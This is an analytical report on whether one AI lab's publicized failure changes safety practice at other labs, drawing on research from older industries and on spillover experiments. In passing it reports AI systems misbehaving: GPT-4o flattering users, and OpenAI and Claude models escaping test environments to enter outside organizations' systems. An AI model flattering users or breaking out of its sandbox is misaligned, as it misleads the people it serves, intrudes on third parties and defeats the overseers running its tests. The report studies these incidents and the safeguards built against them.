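# How publicized failures of one AI lab affect safety practices at the others

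## What is being asked and what would count as an answer

The question is whether a publicized failure changes safety practice only at the company whose system failed or across the industry. A publicized failure is harmful or embarrassing conduct by an AI system that the press reports widely and ties to a named company. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025. Both companies took the faulty version offline within days. It is harder to establish what other firms with comparable products did. They could have ignored the episode, copied a narrow fix, checked their own systems or adopted a lasting rule.

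One firm's failure can harm other firms' reputation, sales or share price, because customers and investors may think less of every chatbot after one misbehaves. This harm is called spillover. Several firms may also face the same law, lawsuit, official inquiry or customer demand. A failure can cause this shared pressure, but pressure that had already been building for years is easy to mistake for an effect of the failure.

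### How a company changes what a chatbot does

A company can change a chatbot's behavior at several points, and the point it chooses largely determines how quickly the change takes effect and how long it lasts.

Training affects a model more deeply than other safety practices do, because its results become part of the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the GPT-4o episode, describes the usual sequence. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write answers and score them with "reward signals", which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Each adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. The overall effect is hard to predict. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial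 alone, together made GPT-4o flatter users.

A company can change a model's behavior quickly, without a full update, by editing its system prompt, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025). A system prompt is text that the company places at the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The programmer Simon Willison published a leaked GPT-4o prompt that included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference." OpenAI replaced that prompt in its first attempt to stop the model's flattery. It released the new prompt late on a Sunday night, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Elon Musk's company xAI also changed the prompt first in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok 4 had been consulting Musk's opinions before answering. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI rewrote the instructions and promised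 "a fix to the underlying model" later.

Instructions of this kind do not reach every product built on a model. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, notes that updates to the prompt in the company's apps do not apply to the interface developers use to build their own products. Instructions can also be dropped when a newer model no longer needs them. Willison compared two versions of Claude in April 2026 and found that Anthropic had removed a reminder of who the US president was, because the newer model had more recent knowledge. The removal of an instruction may therefore mean that training has made it unnecessary. Outsiders often cannot tell, since Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, and other companies may publish none.

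Filters work outside the model, so a model can have safety training and still run without them. Many filters are classifiers, separate programs that examine what a user sends or what the model writes and block some of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems. The models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the conduct.

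Age limits change the product for only some users. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it judges to be under 18 into a version of ChatGPT with stricter protections (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It estimates whether a user is a minor from how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the age the user gives.

A company can also withdraw a feature. Google paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024, and Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, promised extensive testing before the feature returned. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites that pause as a minor example of cutting off access to a model, which companies could do if the model caused a real emergency. Withdrawing a feature is fast and doesn't require diagnosing the fault, but users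 lose its harmless uses too.

### Patches, anticipatory policies and norms

A patch is a narrow restriction or correction that a company makes in response to a specific failure. Typical patches include a new line in the system prompt and a paused feature. An anticipatory policy is a written rule or commitment that a company adopts before the failure it is meant to prevent.

A company can have a policy without applying it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had "an entire section" on the subject. Yet OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company began adding one only after it rolled that version back. Comparing patches with anticipatory policies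 therefore requires checking whether the company tested its products against the policy. It also requires tracking the patch over time, because a test added in reaction to one embarrassment can become a routine part of every launch.

The same rule can come before one failure and after another. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid problems already seen in image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google took those precautions before Gemini's own failure but after the failures of earlier systems. Raghavan did not name those systems, so the passage is evidence that Google learned from earlier failures in the field, but it does not link the precautions to any one company's mistake.

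An industry norm is a practice that most comparable firms follow and that critics fault the others for lacking. When Anthropic began publishing its system prompts, ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* described the decision as rare for the industry, so at that point it was one company's practice rather than a norm. If five firms block the same embarrassing request for a month, but nobody would object if they stopped, that is not a norm either.

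### Five steps of spread

This report rates other firms' responses on a five-step scale of commitment, because a permanent test commits a firm to more than a press statement does.

| Step | What the firm does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No change | Carries on as before | Similar conduct in tests before and after the failure |
| 2. Public statement | Comments, reassures customers or promises action | A dated statement |
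| 3. One-off fix or self-review | Patches its product, or checks its own systems or records because another firm failed | Changed conduct in tests, or published findings |
| 4. Standing practice | Repeats the check, or keeps the rule, for later products | The same test in one release after another |
| 5. Shared written standard or legal duty | Accepts or falls under a text that binds several firms | The text and the list of firms it covers |

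Outsiders can easily mistake a statement for a fix, because most of them learn of both from the news. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses that media articles reported after AI incidents, and they caution that a reported response may be only an announced commitment. A promise belongs on step 2 until there is some sign that the company kept it.

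A step 3 response becomes step 4 when it is repeated. Anthropic's search through its old test records in July 2026 was a single self-review, so it counts as step 3. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later listed monitoring that can intervene in real time among the defenses its test environments had needed. If such monitoring runs in all later tests, Anthropic will have reached step 4. The firm that failed can also move up the scale. OpenAI has begun to report tests of its protections for under-18s in its system cards, the documents a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, so readers can check from one model to the next whether the tests continue.

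A norm can form without step 5, once most firms have made a practice standard and critics notice which firms have not. A legal duty can also exist while few firms comply with it. The scale measures only how far a response spreads and how long it is likely to last, so a useless safeguard that every firm must adopt by law would still be at step 5.

### Why a later change does not prove influence

If company A fails in public and company B tightens its safeguards a month later, B may have learned from A, but there are at least three other explanations.

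B may have already planned the change. When OpenAI announced that it was rolling out age prediction, it noted that it had previously shared early plans for the feature. If another company's chatbot had caused a scandal involving a teenager between those plans and the launch, an observer who knew only the launch date could easily have concluded that the scandal prompted the feature.

A and B may also face the same pressure. Panzer (2026) mentioned both European Union requirements and seven lawsuits from 2025 over psychological harm in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, a short news item on that January 2026 launch. Any of these might have contributed to the launch. Regional rules can bind several firms, and lawyers who have sued one chatbot company can sue another, so two firms may make the same change without either paying attention to the other.

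Finally, B may have failed too. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. Anthropic's later changes are harder to attribute to the disclosure, because by then it had its own failures to fix. The disclosure may still have contributed indirectly, if Anthropic would otherwise have found the incidents later or missed them.

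A company's stated reasons for a change are better evidence than timing alone, though companies choose which reasons to publish. Dated plans are better still, because they can show whether lab B had decided on the change before lab A's failure became known.

The choice of cases is another problem. Popchanovska and colleagues worked from 9,705 entries in three collections of publicly reported incidents, with one media article for each entry. Such collections omit failures that no journalist or campaigner noticed. Studying only the most famous incidents worsens this problem, because the response helps make an incident famous. An apology or a withdrawn product gives reporters another story to write. Famous failures would then seem to provoke strong reactions even if most failures provoke none.

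The opposite bias is also possible, because a firm that quietly fixes its product after reading about a competitor's trouble leaves nothing for a database to record. Even serious incidents can go unnoticed. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organizations whose systems Claude entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A fairer study would pair each famous failure with an equally serious one that got little coverage, and compare what other firms did after each.

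### A worked comparison

An analyst can separate the effect of a failure from changes that were coming anyway by comparing two safeguards, only one of which bears directly on the failure. In an invented example, a chatbot flatters its users, the press covers it for weeks, and an analyst looks at five other firms. The safeguard that bears on the failure is a test for flattery before each launch. The analyst compares it with a test for leaks of personal data, which costs about as much and has nothing to do with the scandal.

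| Safeguard | Firms using it before | Firms using it after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery test (touched by the failure) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 60 points |
| Data-leak test (untouched) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 40 points |

Looking at the flattery test alone, one would credit the failure with a rise of 60 percentage points. But the data-leak test rose by 40 points with no scandal behind it, perhaps because all five firms were hiring safety staff. Subtracting that background rise leaves

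(80 − 20) − (60 − 20) = 20 points,

and at most those 20 points should go to the failure's credit. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design", meaning a design that looks for causes where nobody could run an experiment.

The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the failure, the flattery test would have gained as many firms as the data-leak test did. If that holds exactly, the effect is 20 points. If a lawsuit over flattery was already pushing firms toward the test, adoption would have risen by more than 40 points without the failure, and the failure caused less than 20 points of the rise, possibly none. It is therefore safer to treat 20 points as an upper limit.

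The ceiling holds only if the scandal did not affect adoption of the data-leak test. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that the standard model rules out effects on the comparison group. If one of the two firms that newly adopted the data-leak test did so because the flattery scandal had frightened its managers into a general review, then the background rise was only 20 points, and the failure raised adoption of the flattery test by 40 points. The calculation would therefore understate the effect of a failure that made the whole industry more careful. The model also assumes that the failure had no effect before it was publicized. If some firms heard of the flattery privately and added a test before the press coverage began, the "before" column already contains part of the effect.

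Knowing that the two safeguards had spread at the same pace in earlier years helps but is not conclusive. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that trends that were parallel before an event might have diverged afterward even without it. The starting points also matter, because trends that are parallel on one scale of measurement are typically not parallel on another (*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, 2025). The invented figures avoid this problem because both safeguards start with one firm, so adding two firms and tripling the number both predict three. If the flattery test had started with two firms, adding two would predict four, while tripling would predict six, which is more than the five firms in the group.

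The industry is also small. Among five firms, a difference of twenty percentage points is one company's decision, and Roth and colleagues note that the usual statistical methods can perform poorly when few groups are affected. A dated record of why one company acted may therefore be more informative than the percentage.

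## Theory and the record of older industries

Chemical makers, airlines, banks, drug companies and nuclear utilities have all had to decide how to respond to a failure at another firm. Researchers have studied some of these industries for decades, and they could often count accidents or emissions instead of relying on company announcements. They have proposed several reasons why one firm's failure might change another's conduct, and some of those reasons have little to do with improving safety.

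### How a failure might reach other firms

In an invented case, company A's coding assistant deletes a customer's records and the press reports it widely. Company B sells a similar assistant.

B might learn from the episode, which researchers call vicarious learning. To do so, B has to hear of the failure, find out what caused it, recognize the same weakness in its own assistant and correct it. Publicity helps mainly with the first step. If A apologizes without explaining the cause, B's engineers know that such deletions happen, but they can't tell whether to look for a missing permission check or a fault in training. So if B is learning this way, its response should depend on how much A discloses and how similar the two products are. B should also respond to failures that got little press, provided it learns the details.

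One lab's failure can also affect safety practices at the others by damaging their reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) describe firms in an industry as sharing a "reputation commons", a good name that any one of them can damage. Customers can't see how careful each firm is, so B loses business even though its assistant deleted nothing. B now wants every competitor to behave well but can't bring that about alone, so the firms may set up a joint program. But B's problem is what customers think, and it can change that by making its product safer or by reassuring people. It can also let other firms pay to improve the industry's reputation, since it benefits even if it pays nothing.

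Fear of regulation also depends on the difficulty of telling firms apart. Barnett and King cite Superfund, the US program for cleaning up toxic waste. The government could not determine which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. If B expects similar treatment, it may tighten its safeguards or sign a voluntary code to make a law look unnecessary. It would favor measures that legislators can see, and would probably reduce its effort if the proposed law failed.

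B may also copy a company it respects, C. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call such pressures "mimetic" and distinguish them from shaming by other firms and from the gradual spread of new values. B is responding to what C does, so A's failure matters only if it prompted C to act. B might adopt C's safeguard even if B's own assistant cannot delete anything. Copying can spread an empty formality through an industry as quickly as a useful test.

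Finally, B may decide that the failure is A's problem. Companies have limited attention, and Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, asked why the US chemical industry noticed some environmental events and ignored others. They compared eight events between 1960 and 1995 in matched pairs. In one pair, the *Burmah Agate* spilled 10.7 million gallons of oil off Texas in 1979 and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10.8 million in Alaska in 1989, but only the second ranked as extremely important in the literature the researchers drew on. Another pair was two books. The trade journal *Chemical Week* gave Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* substantial coverage and *The Limits to Growth* very little.

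Hoffman and Ocasio infer that an industry pays attention to an event when outsiders hold it accountable or when insiders worry about its image. Attention lasts if the argument over accountability continues and the event clashes with how the industry sees itself. They chose the eight cases to develop a theory, so the inference still needs testing on other events. If it holds for AI, a failure that looks like one lab's eccentric choice will draw little response from other labs, however much harm it did.

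The last column gives steps on the five-step scale, from no change (1) to a shared written standard or legal duty (5).

| Mechanism | What company B would do | How long it would last | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Look for the same fault and correct it | Lasting if B adds a test to every release, otherwise until the next redesign | 3–4 |
| Shared reputation | Reassure customers, then join a collective program | The program may last while changing little inside B | 2 or 5 |
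| Fear of regulation | Adopt safeguards that legislators can see | As long as the threat, or longer if an inspector can check | 3–5 |
| Imitation | Copy C's safeguard, perhaps with C's wording | Lasting once critics expect it, whether or not it works | 3–4 |
| Distancing | Explain why its product is different, or stay silent | Nothing to last | 1–2 |

One act can fit several rows. A company may sign a safety code because it has learned something, or because it wants to calm its customers or head off a law. An outsider can't tell which from the signature alone and has to look at what the company does afterward. The chemical industry is unusual because researchers could see what companies did after signing.

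### Responsible Care after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster quickly affected other chemical companies, as insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals. Union Carbide's chairman called it an industry issue rather than a Carbide issue. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled realizing that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt."

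The industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, still took almost five years to adopt a common program. King and Lenox cite surveys in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The program, called Responsible Care, began in October 1989, and every member of the association had to adopt it. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce waste, for instance, but each firm decided by how much. Firms graded their own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider checked it.

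Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of the others. Their sample covers 735 firms and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For every firm, they estimated how its shares would normally have moved with the market over the five days after an accident and counted any shortfall from that estimate as the harm.

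The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their expected value on average. Other firms in the same part of the industry lost an average of about 0.3 percent per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount afterward. The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall, because only about 4 percent of the observations, or roughly four accidents, date from before Bhopal. Barnett and King tested whether the fall reflected fading memories of the disaster by adding the time since Bhopal to their model, but it explained nothing further.

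They also looked at whose accidents had become less harmful. Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Once the program was running, that extra cost disappeared. Members enjoyed no better protection than non-members when someone else had an accident, so the benefit went to the whole industry. (Share volatility gives a different picture. Barnett (2007), in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, found that it rose after Bhopal and later fell for members only.)

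A fall in spillover could mean that the chemical industry had become safer or that investors had become calmer. King and Lenox's data are relevant to this question. Since 1987 the US government has required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the program in 1990.

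Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler of two statistical models, they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes typically vary by about 0.4. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

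Another of their tests has the form of the difference-in-differences calculation for the flattery safeguard. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 10.8 percentage points. For members it rose by 1.7 points. Subtracting the background rise leaves

1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 points,

where a program that worked should have produced a positive number. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the comparison group did not escape the program's influence, and the subtraction understates what the program achieved. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

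A larger gap in this evidence is that Bhopal was an accident, while King and Lenox measured mainly routine pollution. Member firms could have become better at preventing explosions without emitting any less, and neither study tests that. Together, the studies do show that spillover can vanish while members improve an important part of their conduct no faster than other firms do. Barnett and King think communication most likely explains why spillover vanished. Under the program's first code, firms gave thousands of plant tours and told neighbors about the risks, and the association spent millions on advertising. An accident at a familiar plant then alarmed people less. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears.

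King and Lenox blame opportunism, meaning that firms took the benefits of membership without doing the work. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, because a company that had signed the same code as everyone else was harder to single out. After an accident, it could also argue that it had followed accepted practice. The association had not expelled any member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Barnett and King report that new leaders later disciplined some members, after articles suggested that the program was not reducing pollution.

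AI companies that sign a joint commitment after a scandal could repeat this history. Step 5 on the scale would then be easy to document, but it would provide little evidence of whether the companies had changed their products.

### The nuclear inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and assess one another's plants. Its founding chairman explained why: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King quote the line from the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the same idea. Every company had a lot at stake. When Barnett and King wrote in 2008, US regulators had approved no new nuclear plant since the accident.

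Nuclear utilities thus had the same motive as chemical firms, since any one of them could ruin the reputation they shared. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and they describe three advantages it had over Responsible Care. Few companies were involved. Government regulation limited competition among them, so a utility that spent money on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to one that did not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," also backed INPO with its power to close a plant.

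The institute did not need to punish a stubborn member itself, because it could pass its assessment to the commission. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had done so twice in about twenty years. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Referrals can be rare even when the threat of one is effective, because a utility that knows a bad report can lead to a shutdown has every reason to act on the institute's private criticism.

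It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the commission could inspect and close plants without it and no similar group of American reactors stayed outside the institute for comparison. King and Lenox accordingly hypothesize that industry self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders," who must know enough to judge a firm's conduct and have no stake in the verdict. Regulators, independent certifiers or even the press could fill this role, though the press would need data on each firm's performance. Trade associations are poorly placed to impose the penalties themselves, partly because antitrust law often restricts how competitors may penalize one another.

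A scandal can convince companies that they share a fate, as Bhopal and Three Mile Island did in the chemical and nuclear industries. Whether the companies then change what they do seems to depend on whether an outsider can check. Publicity about one AI lab's failure could likewise convince the other labs that they share a fate without changing their practices.

### Learning from one's own failures and from other firms'

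Organizations learn from their own failures. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied attempts to launch rockets into orbit, where failure is hard to hide. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organizations retained 89 percent of the knowledge they had gained from failures and 34 percent of what they had gained from successes.

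These percentages come from a statistical model. Knowledge can't be measured directly, so the model infers it from how strongly past launches predict later results. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes two space shuttle flights that illustrate the underlying idea. A piece of insulation broke off *Atlantis* during its launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated little. The following year another piece broke off during the launch of *Columbia*, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. NASA then suspended shuttle flights. The flaw could have been found after either flight, but only the disaster led to a major inquiry, which recommended 29 changes.

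Anthropic's test incidents of 2026 fit this pattern, since the company looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. The older industries offer less evidence that an event at one company leads another to look for its own incidents.

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that US commercial banks could improve their chances of survival by learning from other institutions that had failed or nearly failed, including thrifts, which are savings institutions in a neighboring line of business. Local experience helped more, presumably because nearby lenders have similar borrowers. The study measured survival, though, and a bank can survive by becoming more cautious in ways that do nothing for its customers. If distance matters for AI as well, it would be distance between products, so a failure in one companion chatbot would teach other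 makers of companions more than it would teach makers of coding tools.

Aviation is the usual model of an industry whose companies learn from each other's accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and determines their causes, whether or not the press covers them. Its report on a 1997 Southwest Airlines accident, in which one passenger was seriously injured, lists six causes: birds entered an engine, the pilot rejected the takeoff improperly, a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, without consulting colleagues and without finding out where the suspected fire was, and the airline had not trained all its crew members to work together. Another airline could read that list and check its own training.

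Airline accident rates fell steeply. American Airlines, for example, had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. Better aircraft and other technology account for part of such a decline. Some airlines improved more than others, although all had the same regulator and could read the same reports. Haunschild and Sullivan tried to explain these differences in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), using data on US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted an airline as having learned if its rate of accidents and lesser incidents fell after allowing for other factors.

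Airlines learned more from errors with varied causes than from repeated errors with the same cause. An executive described two accidents at one airline within a year. A pilot had taken off without having the ice removed from the plane, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to put covers back on the engines. If only one of these accidents had happened, the airline could easily have blamed the people involved. After both, it found a common cause in a culture that prized on-time departures above almost everything.

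This benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which are simpler organizations. Generalist airlines learned instead from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology. Some firms learn from their competitors' accidents, but they don't always do so, even in aviation. Haunschild and Sullivan mention the Concorde that crashed in 2000. British Airways had recommended changes to the water deflector in 1995, but investigators found that Air France, which flew the same model, had not made them.

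Researchers have also studied railroads. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* cites Baum and Dahlin's 2007 railroad study among the work that connects failures with efforts to prevent the next one. None of this research isolates the effect of publicity. Airlines receive findings about obscure accidents as well as famous ones, and a banker can follow a local competitor's troubles without any national scandal. The evidence that firms learn from one another's failures is therefore evidence for the value of detailed information. A widely reported AI failure with no published cause lacks the information that firms in these older industries seem to have learned from.

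### Forgetting

Firms may forget what they have learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that companies alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals, and that serious errors push them toward safety. Their evidence, summarized in UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), comes from 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of them had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterward these companies tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. They also applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers treat as a sign that attention had moved away from innovation. The extra caution declined over time.

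The researchers attribute the decline to staff turnover, reorganizations, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods in which nothing went wrong. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro attributes it to outside pressure weakening as the media and the public move on, and to the false sense of security a company gets from early success in preventing a similar failure.

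Polidoro and his colleagues found no company in their sample that excelled at safety and innovation at the same time. This finding is relevant to AI companies, which compete by releasing new models quickly. The drug companies in the study were also reacting to their own errors. If caution fades even after a company's own error, it probably fades sooner after another company's, although the study didn't measure that.

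Liu and Triantis turned the theory into a computer simulation. In their model, a firm gains knowledge while its attention to safety is high and loses knowledge once that attention falls below the level of knowledge already reached. How long a firm takes to respond to an error affects how well it learns in later cycles. Firms that concentrate on safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The simulation contains no new data, so it can show only that the theory is consistent and what it implies.

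In rocketry, some lessons from failures did not last. In May 1986 a Delta rocket broke up after a wire rubbed against its structure and short-circuited. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* describes a thorough response by the launch industry. Special teams inspected the wiring of existing rockets and found much to criticize, and engineers ran new tests on insulation and developed tools and procedures to prevent damage before launch. Yet in August 1998 a Titan rocket from a different manufacturer was lost because of a chafed wire.

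Madsen and Desai's estimate gives an idea of what twelve years can do. If organizations keep 89 percent of their knowledge from failure each year, and the rate stays constant, then after twelve years they have

0.89¹² ≈ 0.25,

or about a quarter of what they started with. The assumption of a constant rate is crude, and the figure averages over many kinds of knowledge. Still, retention that looks excellent after one year is compatible with losing most of a lesson in little more than a decade.

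New companies can repeat faults that are decades old. The first three flights of SpaceX's Falcon 1 all failed, and The Space Review compares them with problems engineers had met in the 1950s and 1960s, including fuel sloshing in the tanks and a spent stage that kept drifting forward on leftover thrust. SpaceX did avoid a more recent problem. A Delta 3 had run out of hydraulic fluid on its first flight, and SpaceX designed the Falcon to use its own fuel as hydraulic fluid. The essay says the older lessons were lost because "no one wrote down all this stuff" and the people who knew it were retiring. The US Air Force had tried to solve this by creating the Aerospace Corporation, whose engineers had long experience and enough independence to bring up unpleasant facts from decades earlier. The essay's examples were chosen to make a case, so they don't show how often lessons get lost.

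A software company can preserve the lesson of a failure more easily, by turning the failure into an automatic test and running it on every new model. The test will work even if everyone who remembers the failure has left. But someone must still decide to keep the test, and to hold back a release when a model does badly on it. Those decisions are subject to all the pressures that made the drug companies less cautious over time.

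### What carries over to AI

Much of what older industries learned from failures depended on investigators who did not work for the organization that had failed. The commission that examined the loss of *Columbia* reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. AI companies usually investigate themselves. OpenAI wrote the main account of why GPT-4o flattered its users, and Anthropic wrote the account of its own models' intrusions. Such accounts can appear quickly and contain technical detail, but other firms learn only what the failing firm is willing to publish, and concerns about customers and possible lawsuits may limit that.

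Aviation also has an agreed unit of failure. US rules define an accident as an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. Dividing accidents by departures gives a rate that anyone can follow over time. No comparable definition establishes when a chatbot's flattery counts as an accident, and only the companies know how many conversations took place without trouble. Collections of AI incidents that rely on press reports can't supply that total. King and Lenox point out that the smoke screen works only while outsiders find it hard to judge a member's performance. They could judge it because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. System cards give outsiders something to compare, but each lab largely chooses what to test and report.

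An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about one part stays useful for a long time, but refitting a fleet is slow and expensive. AI companies replace their models within months. They can get a correction to users the same day, but the next model can lose it. Lessons about procedure, such as testing for flattery before a launch, should therefore last much longer than lessons about a particular model's quirks.

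Of these conditions, the small number of firms carries over best to AI. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each has a large stake in the industry's reputation and can monitor the others, much as the nuclear utilities could. Several already exchange safety information through a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. But these companies compete hard for the same customers, while regulation sheltered the utilities from much of that competition. The leading labs also look more like the chemical firms of 1989 when it comes to enforcement, because no US agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and an AI company that ignored its peers' criticism would not risk being shut down for it.

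## Experiments and share-price studies on blame spreading between firms

A lab suffers from a competitor's failure only if customers, investors or lawmakers extend the blame to it. The shared-reputation theory assumes that they do, and Barnett and King found such losses among chemical companies in some years but not others. People asked for their opinions after a scandal readily extend the blame. Investors do so mainly after severe accidents, and competitors sometimes gain.

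### Scandals and competing brands

Roehm and Tybout's *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006) used three experiments to identify when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of others. As Longoni, Cian and Kyung summarize the result in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), a scandal spreads if either the brand or the thing that went wrong is typical of the product category. A scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat can therefore hurt Wendy's. By the same reasoning, a scandal over a popular chatbot inventing facts should damage other chatbots more than one over a feature that only one company offers.

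People also consider whether the cause lies with the firm or with its industry. In *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, Chang and Rim (2026) gave 209 online participants a news article about a fictitious solar company that advertised its panels as 32 percent efficient when the true figure was 13 percent. One group had first read that the company had a history of such claims, and another had read that the practice was widespread in the industry. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the cause lay with the company or the industry. Reading about the company's history moved the average rating about 0.7 points toward the company, and reading that such claims were widespread moved it about 0.6 points toward the industry. Participants who blamed the industry more also trusted it less and thought other solar firms were more likely to have the same problem.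 A second experiment, about a failure of competence rather than honesty, gave consistent results.

If people judge AI companies this way, a lab that fails repeatedly helps its competitors, because the public comes to see the problem as specific to that lab. But Chang and Rim deliberately chose an unfamiliar industry and an invented firm, so their findings may not apply to people who use several chatbots every week and can weigh a news article against their own experience.

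Blame can also reduce sales. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) describes a study of car recalls that linked a 1 percent increase in concerns about a rival model to $3.8 million a month in lost sales. According to the article, advertising an apology can make things worse by drawing attention to the crisis.

A competitor that denies having the same problem takes a similar risk, since the denial may prompt customers to make a connection they had not considered. Laufer, a researcher quoted in Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'*, recommends watching social media first and issuing a denial if people are linking the company to the crisis. A lab that took this advice would often say nothing in public about a competitor's failure, regardless of what it was doing to its own models.

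### Whether people blame all AI systems

Longoni and her colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures of government AI. In one, 205 people read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size among technology workers who read about a different failure.

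Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference. They attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike, and tested that explanation by changing what participants knew about the second system.

| What the experiment compared | Participants | Average rating that the next one would fail (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm or a person | 502 | Algorithm 5.44, person 4.77 |
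| An algorithm, with or without a note that such systems differ greatly | 403 (including groups who read about a person) | Without the note 5.28, with it 4.64 |
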